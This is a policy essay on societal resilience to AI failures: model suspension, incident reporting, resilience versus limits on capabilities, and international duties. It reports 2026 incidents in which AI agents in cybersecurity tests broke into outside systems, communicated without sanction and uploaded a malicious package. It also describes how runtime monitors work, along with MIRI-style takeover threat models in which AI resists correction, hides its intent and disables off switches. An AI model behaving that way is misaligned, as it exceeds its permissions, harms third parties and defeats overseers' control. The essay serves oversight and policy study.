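A suspension works only if users reach the model through servers that somebody can switch off, so it cannot stop people from running copies of an open-weight model they have already downloaded. Officials can slow the spread by asking websites to stop offering the weights and cloud companies to cut off particular users. Beyond that, they have to focus on warning and protecting likely victims.

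Suspension can also do serious harm. Suppose 100 hospitals use the same model, and without it each can provide only 60% of its normal service. If the model is suspended, the hospitals together lose 100 × 0.4 × 24 = 960 service-hours a day. If they have practised a fallback that keeps service at 90%, the loss falls to 100 × 0.1 × 24 = 240 service-hours a day. An official could then justify suspending the model over a danger one quarter as large.

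Gruetzemacher makes a similar argument about far more extreme measures, including shutting down networks or power supplies to stop an AI system that is working against human control. Losing power could endanger people on life support, and losing digital infrastructure could break supply chains. He expects leaders to be more willing to order a shutdown if they know society can survive it, so he treats stockpiles of food and medicine as part of AI safety.

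For accidents, he recommends "circuit-breakers", automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. Operators could install these now with fairly little political difficulty. They would have to set them carefully, because a cut-off that reacts to a false alarm can cause an outage, or prolong one as the health checks at AWS did in October 2025.

A partial suspension is often better. The pharmacy's developer could stop the agent from placing orders but let it draft them for a pharmacist to check. Hospitals and utilities could have a few extra hours to change over, unless the model was endangering their own patients or customers.

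### Emergency plans and exercises

Most published plans for AI emergencies are still proposals. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) recommended that the US government create an AI emergency unit, write plans with clear triggers and practise them in regular drills. They noted that the government's National Preparedness Report did not mention AI. They also wanted inspectors based inside AI companies, as in nuclear power stations, and a hotline staffed by people who understand AI. In one of their scenarios, employees of a developer are worried about a dangerous new system but don't know whom to call. A hotline would cost less than most of the other measures and would have some value even without them.

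Another proposal, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), would require developers to decide before release which events count as incidents, and to notify a government agency promptly when one occurs. The agency would coordinate containment and could then examine the system closely to prepare for future threats. Settling the definitions early avoids arguments during a crisis, but developers would also need a way to report unforeseen events.

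China can build on its general Emergency Response Law, which divides emergency management into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that much of the technical work remained, such as deciding which capabilities should trigger a stronger response.

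*Taking control* (2023) proposed drills in which regulators measure how long it takes to halt a training run or withdraw a deployed system. It proposed them for a new multinational body, but a national regulator could run them too. The drills should also time how long hospitals take to switch to their fallbacks, and include an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw. Otherwise officials may come to rely on being able to shut a system down, which won't be possible in some emergencies.

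### The incidents of 2026

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI dates the incident from 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents were involved in unsanctioned communication that week. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, eight days after that period ended. Anthropic later said that, unlike in this case, its own victims had noticed nothing, which suggests that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself.

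Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, investigated with two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises, according to METR's account, which beSpacific republished. They said that, apart from exceptions they noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Six days is still very little time for an incident on this scale, and they focused mostly on a single week.

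OpenAI reported in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it had since extended its monitoring to every evaluation of its most capable models and every run in which it trains them by trial and reward.

California sued the company on 16 November, almost four months after the disclosure. The state alleges, but has yet to prove, that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Unlike METR, a court can force a company to hand over evidence and can penalise it, but it works too slowly to help contain an incident.

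#### Anthropic

Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked its own tests and found that Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during exercises that should have had no internet access. The dates come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and its later updates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems |
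| April | The earliest of three further incidents took place |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in |
| 23 July | Anthropic began its review and stopped all its cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic identified three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notified its testing partner, Irregular, and contacted the three affected organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic published its account |
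| August | Anthropic found the January incident while gathering records for METR |
| September | Anthropic disclosed the January incident and revised its explanation of the others |

By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest April incident had gone undetected for at least 85 days, and the January one for about seven months. Telling the victims three days sooner would have helped a little, since the delay included a weekend, but detecting the April incident in half the time would have saved six weeks.

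The fastest response came from outside Anthropic. In one incident, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. PyPI's automated security removed it after roughly an hour, but 15 systems had already downloaded and run it. No one traced the package to Anthropic until the company searched its own records.

Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test runs in July but missed the January incident. It reported in September that it had then widened the search to 481 million records and found no other cases of similar severity.

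Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company changed after the incidents. It paused its cybersecurity tests and added a monitor that blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now confirm that a test is isolated before it begins, tell the model explicitly what is off limits and monitor it continuously. In later checks, the new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents, but another set of monitors, which review records afterwards, would have missed the PyPI incident. The improvement therefore depends heavily on running the live monitors wherever a powerful model runs.

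Anthropic has given METR broader access than OpenAI did. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. However, the arrangement is still voluntary, and Anthropic accepted the investigator. The Decoder reported that, shortly after the Hugging Face disclosure, METR called for AI companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or review the findings.

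#### Would the reporting laws have applied?

Neither company reported deaths or injuries, so California's loss-of-control category probably would not apply. Its deception category might cover some of the OpenAI agents' behaviour, but only if that behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk.

The EU's Code of Practice fits better, because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches. It is unclear whether these include attacks during a developer's own tests. If the Code applied to Anthropic's incidents, a report was due by 29 July, five days after Anthropic identified them and a day before the company told the public. Anthropic's July account lists the organisations the company notified and does not mention a regulator.

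### Public reports or confidential ones?

In the United States, aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately after an accident. The board investigates independently and publishes its findings, but lawyers cannot use its conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages.

In aviation, near misses go through a separate, confidential channel. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can report them to NASA, which cannot punish anyone and removes identifying details before it shares the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes.

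The events of July are the best evidence for public reporting of AI incidents. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure and found three incidents the next day. If OpenAI had filed only a confidential report in California, Anthropic might have learned nothing from it for months. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

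*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that incident reports can reveal harms that regulators did not know to look for. It also says that reporting should cost fairly little, because a company has to write a report only when something goes wrong.

The main argument for confidentiality is that people report less when they expect punishment. California's lawsuit may make other developers more cautious about what they publish, even if the suit is justified. Published details of an attack can also help imitators.

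Publishing quickly can also lead to mistakes about the cause. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to a fault in the models' behaviour. In September it withdrew that explanation after finding that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It blamed the earlier mistake partly on its wish to disclose quickly. This is a reason to publish in stages, with the basic facts within days and the causes later. The Commission's form already does this by leaving the definitive root cause to a final report.

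No-blame reporting would be harder to arrange for AI than for aviation. NASA can keep a pilot's report anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies build leading AI models, so readers could often guess which one an anonymous report described. An AI company that reports a mistake may also lose customers and face lawsuits, whereas a pilot mostly risks a licence. The company also controls most of the evidence.

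AI needs both mandatory and confidential reporting, divided roughly as in aviation. Developers should have to disclose incidents that harm outsiders, and independent investigators should have a legal right to the records. Confidential reporting suits near misses, especially when employees, testers or customers report them. By this standard, the break-ins at Hugging Face and at Anthropic's victims count as accidents, because real organisations lost control of their systems or data. An aviation-style no-blame scheme would not have protected OpenAI from California's lawsuit.

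At the New Delhi summit in February, the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, called incident reporting one of the most important things to build for advanced AI safety. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), a record of the session, describes sharing information on failures and near misses as the next step. By then, 25 organisations in nine countries had reported under the Hiroshima code of conduct, but their reports describe how companies manage risk in general.

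A near-miss scheme would also need enough people to read the reports it receives. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that AI agents could file incident reports themselves, with filters to keep out spurious ones. AI-generated bug reports have overloaded open-source maintainers, so a new scheme would do better to start with reports from people.

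## Can resilience replace limits on dangerous AI?

Resilience can replace limits on dangerous AI only where a society can recover from the harm. For most misuse, such as attacks on hospitals' computers, limits on who may use a model mainly delay the harm, because other developers soon build equally capable models. But no fallback or repair plan would help people who had permanently lost control to AI systems far more capable than they are. People mainly disagree about how likely such a loss of control is and how much freedom to give up to prevent it.

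In this section, "limits" are any measures that restrict which AI capabilities exist or who has them, such as developer licences, chip export controls or a ban on open-weight models. Researchers often call limits on access "nonproliferation", a term from nuclear weapons policy.

### The case for resilience first

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policymakers should focus on resilience and reject nonproliferation. They expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

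Some researchers doubt that anyone can build a model that criminals cannot misuse, because harm depends on context that the model lacks. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a shoe seller from a password thief. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training can stop the theft without taking a useful tool away from the shoe seller.

Limits also become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper and knowledge spreads. Criminals can ignore licences, and inspectors cannot watch every data centre once a small one is enough to train a dangerous model. If licences leave only a few developers in business, many applications will share the same model and its flaws, so a single attack could affect all of them, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. A government that relied on restricting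 access to a model would have few other defences if the model's weights leaked.

Narayanan and Kapoor's last argument, about legitimacy, is that a liberal state should not justify restricting people's freedom with controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This objection does not apply to paying for better hospital security, which restricts nobody.

The AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to overtake people within about a decade, disputes the idea that wider access makes a society more resilient. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) gives the example of a government that wants to tighten sanctions on terrorists after an attack, which would be easier with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Both sides have a point, because variety protects against a shared fault, but concentration makes deliberate misuse easier to stop.

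Narayanan and Kapoor accept that promoting open-weight models involves a trade-off. It would spread defensive tools and reduce the power of a few companies, but it could make a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, harder to control. They recommend promoting open models cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course would be hard, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

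Limiting what a model learns before its release is a partial answer. Casper and Mindermann describe careful filtering of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove from an open-weight model. A developer could filter out material on making weapons and still publish the weights, though the model would be somewhat less useful to legitimate researchers.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

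Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, is more worried about misuse. She thinks AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release new bioweapons, and that a single attack could be catastrophic. But in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues against trying to indefinitely prevent such capabilities from spreading.

Toner's reason is that the cost of training the best model keeps rising while the cost of matching any given level of performance falls. A level of performance that needs a world-class computing cluster today may need only a gaming chip in a couple of years. She asks readers to imagine that nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

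Toner proposes using the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between a leading developer demonstrating a dangerous capability and that capability becoming widely available. Governments could use this time to train power grid operators, strengthen software and stockpile protective equipment. She supports short delays in releasing the newest models because they lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts would also give people more time to prepare by letting them start sooner.

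Bernardi and colleagues also want adaptation to complement controls on capability, not replace them. They expect controls on the most capable models at any given time to remain feasible for longer than controls on a fixed level of capability. Similarly, Toner argues that export controls cannot stop somebody from running eight chips in a basement, but can realistically reduce the number of developers with hundreds of thousands of chips. Limits are therefore much better at influencing who builds the next leading model than at keeping last year's model from criminals.

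#### A timing example

Suppose hospitals need 18 months to fix their systems, and they start on the day a leading model first shows that it can break into them. Casper and Mindermann estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. Criminals would then have an equally capable model 6 to 15 months before the hospitals finished, and the hospitals would be exposed during that time.

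| What happens | Criminals get the capability after | Hospitals finish after | Months of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further action | 3 to 12 months | 18 months | 6 to 15 |
| Limits delay the open-weight model by 6 months | 9 to 18 months | 18 months | 0 to 9 |
| Funding speeds up repairs by 6 months | 3 to 12 months | 12 months | 0 to 9 |
| Both | 9 to 18 months | 12 months | 0 to 3 |

A month of delay from the limits shortens the hospitals' exposure as much as finishing repairs a month sooner, but only if the hospitals use that month for repairs. If they started repairs only after the first attack, they would be exposed for the full 18 months, however long the limits had held.

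The buffer may be shorter than the gap between models. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the US think tank IAPS, estimates a buffer of three to seven months for Chinese models, which would leave the hospitals exposed for 11 to 15 months. Criminals may not have to wait for a new model, because at least one group got into Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through a vendor, according to Just Security.

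Models that have already been released can also become more capable. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* describes how Niels Provos replicated some of Mythos's findings by using commercially available Claude models with a "harness" (software that organises a model's work). Toner had warned that a new technique of this kind could suddenly make widely available models much better at hacking.

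The threat to hospitals is also growing. IAPS reports a British government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities are doubling every four months. At that pace, they would double more than four times during the 18 months of repairs. Fixing only the flaws that today's model can find would leave a hospital vulnerable to later models, so separate networks and offline backups are better investments.

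The buffer also has drawbacks. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, restricted access delays useful innovations, makes developers' claims harder to check and puts organisations without access at a disadvantage. A small hospital without early access, for example, has to wait for the best defensive tools, even though it may be among the easiest targets.

### How chance and damage combine

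As in the water company example, the expected loss from an event is its probability times the damage it would do. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a wave of AI-assisted attacks will cost hospitals $10 billion in the next decade. The expected loss is $1 billion. Limits that halve the probability would reduce it to $500 million, and so would resilience that halves the damage. Doing both would reduce it to $250 million, a quarter of the original loss.

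The same multiplication means that each approach makes the other less valuable. Limits alone save $500 million, but once resilience halves the damage, the same limits save only $250 million. If the limits cost society $400 million in lost benefits, they are worth having for an unprepared country but not for a prepared one. In such a case resilience can replace limits, provided the damage is repairable.

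A small chance of permanently losing control of AI would add to this expected loss, and no preparation would make that outcome less damaging. Any dollar figure for the damage is artificial, but if it is $10 trillion and the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss rises by $10 billion, to $11 billion. Halving the damage from hospital attacks would reduce that total only to $10.5 billion, while halving the chance of losing control would reduce it to $6 billion.

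If the chance of losing control is instead 0.001%, the total starts at $1.1 billion. Halving the damage to hospitals then saves $500 million, while halving the chance of losing control saves only $50 million, so people whose estimates of that chance differ a hundredfold can have opposite priorities.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI. Insurers can price the risk of car accidents because there have been many of them, but nobody has a comparable record or a precise model for AI catastrophes, so forecasts are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong.

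The AI Futures Project replies that great uncertainty is no reason to act as if something is safe. It gives the example of early March 2020, when some people dismissed the danger of a coronavirus pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions. It also notes that skilled forecasters' estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war have differed by a factor of ten, even though Narayanan and Kapoor treat nuclear war as a less speculative danger. This is a good argument for taking loss of control seriously, but it doesn't settle how much a government should sacrifice to prevent it.

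### When recovery is impossible

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that developers do not know how to give such a system the right goals. The system would tend to resist correction whatever its goals were, because it would be more likely to achieve them if nobody changed them or switched it off. Developers normally improve AI by letting it fail and trying again, which is impossible if one failure kills everyone. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if there is no aggressive policy response.

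In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the US and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research but keep today's safe applications available. They admit that the political will for this does not yet exist.

The means of recovering from a failure can also fail. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* recounts how NASA engineers sent new battery software to the Viking 1 lander on Mars in 1982. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive corrections and NASA lost it for good. A misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with its developers' intentions) could disable monitors, backups and off switches on purpose.

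Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people would notice a system was dangerous long before anyone gave it so much power. If a robot broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. The two also expect stronger infrastructure and better cybersecurity to protect against misaligned AI as well as criminals. MIRI objects that a capable system could behave well until it had a real opportunity to take over, and that no safe test can reproduce that opportunity. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an important engineering problem that AI can help solve.

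The incidents of 2026 weaken the assumption that people will quickly notice bad behaviour. Anthropic did not notice one model's break-in for about seven months, but could still correct the problem once it did.

The AI Futures Project accepts that ordinary controls can work on AI of roughly human ability, but expects them to fail against a superintelligence because they depend on defenders knowing which of their tools they can trust. Defenders can trust a spam filter not to work against them, but an AI system that guards a network might cooperate with an AI system attacking it if both were misaligned.

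Toner does not apply her argument to AI takeover. She writes that people have long experience with powerful tools in bad hands but none with machines that are smarter and more capable than they are. Bernardi and colleagues do include a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers among the problems a society could adapt to. These views are compatible because a government that slowly hands its decisions to AI can still train officials to take them back, as long as it acts before the change becomes irreversible.

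### How the two sides moved closer

In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three members of the opposing camp published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. Both camps agreed that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their view will have failed if developers build and deploy strong AGI within a decade, and that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

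The statement supports independent audits, more technical expertise in government and protection for whistleblowers. But its signatories disagree about how well controls would work on strong AGI. The members of the AI 2027 team expect most controls to fail unless developers also solve alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people intend.

Kapoor and Narayanan softened their position on limits in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). The paper was a reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. In 2025 they had opposed export controls, along with other nonproliferation policies, but they now called controls on chips a modest intervention about which reasonable people can disagree. They also wrote that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the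 short run, and that tests before release could give defenders more time. Their revised position is close to Toner's.

They had also argued in 2025 that automated tools for finding software flaws tend to favour defenders. In 2026 they still expected defenders to adapt, but warned that AI might temporarily upset the balance between attackers and defenders, as early internet worms did. Schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk.

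Kapoor and Narayanan still fear that limits will keep growing. They call an intervention more "extraordinary" the more it responds to expected harm, restricts people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic meets all three criteria fairly well. It followed a demonstration by researchers instead of an attack, it cut off ordinary customers, and a government department issued it by letter. In the hospital example, a pause of less than three weeks would have shortened the exposure by less than that.

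The order also illustrates a political risk. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* notes that the government's new interest in controls followed a public clash over military use of Claude. That timing raised concerns that officials could use safety powers to discipline companies that displease them. Supporters of limits therefore need rules on who can impose them and on what evidence, even if they think AI is very dangerous.

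In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets the warning as a sign that the agencies no longer think it is possible to keep powerful hacking capabilities from malicious users.

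### Does resilience let developers off the hook?

Simons and colleagues describe a possible objection that the language of resilience makes technological change seem inevitable and passes responsibility to the people who have to adjust. Technology companies have used the word in promotional material, including some that opposes regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan list the absence of costs to AI companies as an advantage of resilience. But if developers don't pay for 18 months of repairs at a hospital, patients or taxpayers will. Volunteers who maintain open-source software already spend their own time on flaws that AI has found.

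One answer is that although only a hospital can repair its own network, a government can make AI companies pay part of the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts, and a similar tax could fund hospital security. That tax would have to pay for staff as well as software, since new tools are of little use to a hospital with nobody to install them.

Simons and colleagues respond by assessing the companies themselves, as in their trial on Microsoft. They use the political theorist Langdon Winner's point that a society has the most freedom to shape a technology when first introducing it, which is a reason to put duties on companies now.

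The charge that resilience treats dangerous AI as inevitable is only partly fair. In climate policy, which Bernardi and colleagues use as a comparison, the OECD estimates that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation, and governments have not had to give up on cutting emissions. Assuming that an existing capability will spread is realistic, but it doesn't mean that developers must build the next one.

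#### Could preparation encourage more risk?

A developer or government that expects society to cope with failures may accept more of them. Economists call this moral hazard. In the earlier calculation, if halving the damage leads people to accept twice the chance of an attack, the expected loss stays the same. If they accept three times the chance, it rises by half.

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that much alignment work, though well intended, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. Resilience could have a similar effect if it removed the main objection to releasing a dangerous model.

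The effect on developers is probably limited because they bear little of the damage. A company that doesn't pay when a hospital shuts down gains little if the hospital has a good fallback. Governments are a bigger concern because they have to deal with the consequences and may approve riskier models once they feel prepared. Regulators could guard against this by requiring developers to meet the same safety standards however resilient the country becomes.

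Limits can also cause complacency. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a country that relies on them may neglect its other defences, so that a single breakthrough that makes training cheaper does far more damage. There is little direct evidence of either effect with AI, and neither is a good reason to leave hospitals unprepared.

#### Making a shutdown affordable

Preparation can make strict limits more practical. MIRI's most urgent request is for an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down or ban leading AI projects. MIRI hopes this will attract wider support because it would also help with smaller mishaps, such as AI systems that get stuck in loops and slow down the internet. But it warns that a shutdown becomes more expensive as the economy depends more on AI, and that the chance to keep critical infrastructure independent of AI may be disappearing.

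A government can more easily shut down AI systems if its hospitals can work without them. The joint statement's signatories also agreed that current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems, so such preparation should appeal both to people who expect superintelligence soon and to people who don't expect it at all. Preparation would prevent a permanent loss of control only if officials ordered the shutdown while the AI could still be switched off.

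## What would binding international commitments require?

Binding commitments would have to make it worthwhile for a state to pay for protection that mostly benefits others, and let those others check that it has paid. No international AI agreement does both. The closest precedents, on nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks, require states to warn other countries, but governments have sometimes kept quiet when a warning would have embarrassed them or reduced their trade. No treaty negotiations are planned for either the UN dialogue on AI or the next AI summit, in Geneva in June 2027.

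### Why states pay too little

Suppose five states depend on the same open-source software. One of them could pay programmers 10 to repair it, and each of the five would gain 4. The total benefit would be 20, but the state that paid would get back only 4 and lose 6. Economists call the repaired software a public good because nobody can easily stop the other four states from using it, and their use takes nothing away from the state that paid.

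Now suppose each state could fund one such repair. The table gives the result for any one of them.

| | It pays for its repair | It does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| The other four all pay | 5 × 4 − 10 = +10 | 4 × 4 = +16 |
| None of the other four pays | 4 − 10 = −6 | 0 |

Suppose five states can each pay 10 for a separate repair, and every repair is worth 4 to each state. A state is better off by 6 if it doesn't pay, whatever the others do, so all five may end up with 0 when each could have had 10. A treaty solves this only if breaking it costs a state more than 6, for example because it loses trade worth 8. The states could also split the cost of a single repair, in which case each would pay 2 and come out 2 ahead.

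Many resilience measures don't have a free-rider problem. An ambulance service's paper backup system mostly protects the city that pays for it, so a city that neglects it is more likely to have a tight budget or bad planning than to be free-riding. International commitments add most where the benefits cross borders, as with warnings, shared software, DNA screening and help for countries that cannot pay.

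### Who pays now

The UK's AI Security Institute has awarded seed grants of up to £200,000 each, and up to £4 million in total, for projects to safeguard societal systems. Private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024, more than 6,000 times the grant total. That figure is already out of date, since OpenAI's Stargate project alone involves pledges of $500 billion over four years.

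The largest pledge that mentions resilience is the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion, which covers several causes, only one of which is technical work on AI resilience. If 1% went to resilience, it would receive $250 million, nearly 50 times the British grants. Other company funds are much smaller or have different aims. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million fund for work such as watermarking and public education, and Anthropic committed $10 million to research and policy ideas on AI's economic impact.

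These sums are not directly comparable because the $25 billion is a pledge and the £4 million is a ceiling on awards. A pledge is a promise of future money and an award determines who will get it, but neither means that a hospital has received anything. A treaty that counted pledges would reward states for announcements, so it should count money paid out or, better, what the money bought, such as the number of hospitals with a tested fallback.

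Subsidies are the most direct way to pay for public goods. Volunteers who maintain open-source software can't charge the people they protect, but a government can support them with grants or tax credits. However, subsidies may also pay companies for work they would have done anyway.

Procurement uses money that governments already spend. A health ministry could refuse to buy any AI system whose supplier hasn't shown that hospitals can manage without it for a day. It could also promise to buy a product that nobody makes yet, such as a faster test for a new virus, so that a company can risk developing it. Small countries have little influence over suppliers on their own, but several could write the same requirement into their contracts.

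Liability makes whoever causes harm pay for it, which gives AI developers a reason to prevent it. It works poorly for the largest disasters, because a company worth $10 billion cannot pay for $100 billion of damage. It also often fails to cover damage in other countries. Under the international conventions on nuclear liability, the operator of a power station must compensate victims up to a limit, even if it was not at fault, and must hold insurance or similar funds. But the Soviet Union had not joined these conventions when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid other countries nothing.

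Insurance can reward preparation before anything goes wrong. Suppose a hospital has a 10% chance each year of an AI outage that would cost it $2 million. An insurer has to charge at least $200,000 a year to break even. If a tested fallback cuts the loss to $500,000, the break-even premium falls to $50,000. That saving of $150,000 a year would more than pay for a fallback that costs $100,000 a year. This works if outages at different hospitals are independent. If 1,000 hospitals without fallbacks use the same cloud provider, they could all claim on the same day, for $2 billion in total. Insurers tend to exclude losses like that unless a government agrees to cover losses above a limit.

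### Six duties states could accept

#### Warning other states

After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government made no public announcement for two days, by which time workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted two conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency. One requires a state to warn, directly or through the agency, the countries that an accident may affect if dangerous amounts of radiation could cross a border. Under it, states can choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

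The duty has not always worked. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its nuclear plant there was the source, and no state has accepted responsibility.

The International Health Regulations require governments to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency. For a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, they must report even a single case. Yet the WHO learned of the first COVID-19 cluster from a notice on a Wuhan health authority's website rather than from a formal notification.

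South Africa promptly reported the omicron variant after its scientists found it in November 2021, and within days other countries had banned flights from southern Africa. A government that expects such treatment has a reason to wait for more evidence before reporting. A notification duty for AI would therefore work better if it also limited how other states could penalize the state that reports, for instance by requiring them to justify any trade restriction.

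AI incidents are harder to detect from outside than nuclear accidents, because they release nothing like radiation that other countries can measure. Anthropic took months to notice that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, and a government can report only the incidents it has been told about. Other states could check whether a government had warned them promptly mainly after the fact, by comparing the date of the warning with company records. Governments would resist handing over those records, which could expose a national company's weak security or a flaw that their own intelligence agencies were using.

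States would also have to agree on which incidents need an international response. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, drew up eight criteria for deciding this. They borrowed the idea of an "always notify" list from the health regulations. Under their scheme, an incident goes straight to the top level if a model helps somebody make a weapon of mass destruction, its weights are stolen or its developer loses control of it, even if no one has been harmed yet.

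Gomez and colleagues then tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five qualified for international coordination, two qualified for an alert, and three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, qualified for neither. The trial also exposed weaknesses in existing laws, which assess incidents one at a time. When xAI's chatbot Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour, no single image would have met a high threshold. Gomez and colleagues instead group incidents that share a cause, as the EU's banking rules already do.

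Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If developers had to report whenever such harm exists, the duty would apply permanently and the reports would provide no new information. Gomez and colleagues propose requiring a report when the rate or severity of harm changes abnormally, which is how banks monitor fraud losses.

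#### Helping after an incident

The second convention of 1986 covers assistance. A state that receives a request must promptly decide and say whether it can help, but it doesn't have to help, and it can ask for its costs back. Governments also register in advance the experts and equipment they could send. They have mostly used these arrangements for smaller accidents, such as lost radioactive sources, rather than damaged reactors.

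An international AI agreement could have states register spare computing power, engineers who can rebuild hospital networks, or a model that another country could borrow during an outage. Anyone could check whether a state had answered a request for help. Checking in advance that the spare computers existed and were free would be much harder, since a state short of capacity would want them back.

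A country that needs help has more to hide than the country offering it, because foreign engineers who repair a hospital's network will learn how it works and where it is weak. States might accept help more readily from a neutral body. At the New Delhi summit, Mathias Cormann's panel discussed an international AI incident response centre, which Digital Watch describes as a possible later stage of sharing reports about failures. Such a centre would need enough money to keep engineers on call even in years without incidents.

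#### Keeping essential services running

This duty would fill the gap in the AI Act by making states responsible for hospitals, water and emergency calls when AI fails. It should specify a result, such as an ambulance service that can handle 60% of its normal calls for 24 hours without AI. States could then choose their own methods, and inspectors could check the result by watching a drill.

The International Health Regulations show how difficult it is for countries to meet binding commitments. They required every country to build basic abilities to detect and respond to outbreaks, originally by 2012. By late 2014, only about a third of the parties had told the WHO that they met the standard, based on their own assessments. Many of the others lacked the money and trained staff to meet the legal deadline.

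Governments would resist publishing the results of drills, because a list of hospitals that can't cope without AI would help an attacker. They could publish national totals and show the details only to inspectors from states they trust.

Fallbacks mostly benefit the country that has them. The best reason to require them in a treaty is that they make it easier to suspend a dangerous model, which can protect other countries too.

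#### Practising together

Taking part in exercises would be the easiest duty to verify, because the other participants can see who takes part. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs a large international exercise every few years and much smaller tests of whether national contact points answer. For AI, states could start by calling each other's contact points at night without warning and timing the replies.

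A larger exercise could simulate a faulty update that reaches hospitals in ten countries on the same day. Governments would be reluctant to reveal how slowly their agencies act or which services they would let fail first. Setting the exercise in an invented country would avoid much of this reluctance, but participants would learn less about their own weaknesses.

#### Disclosing resource use

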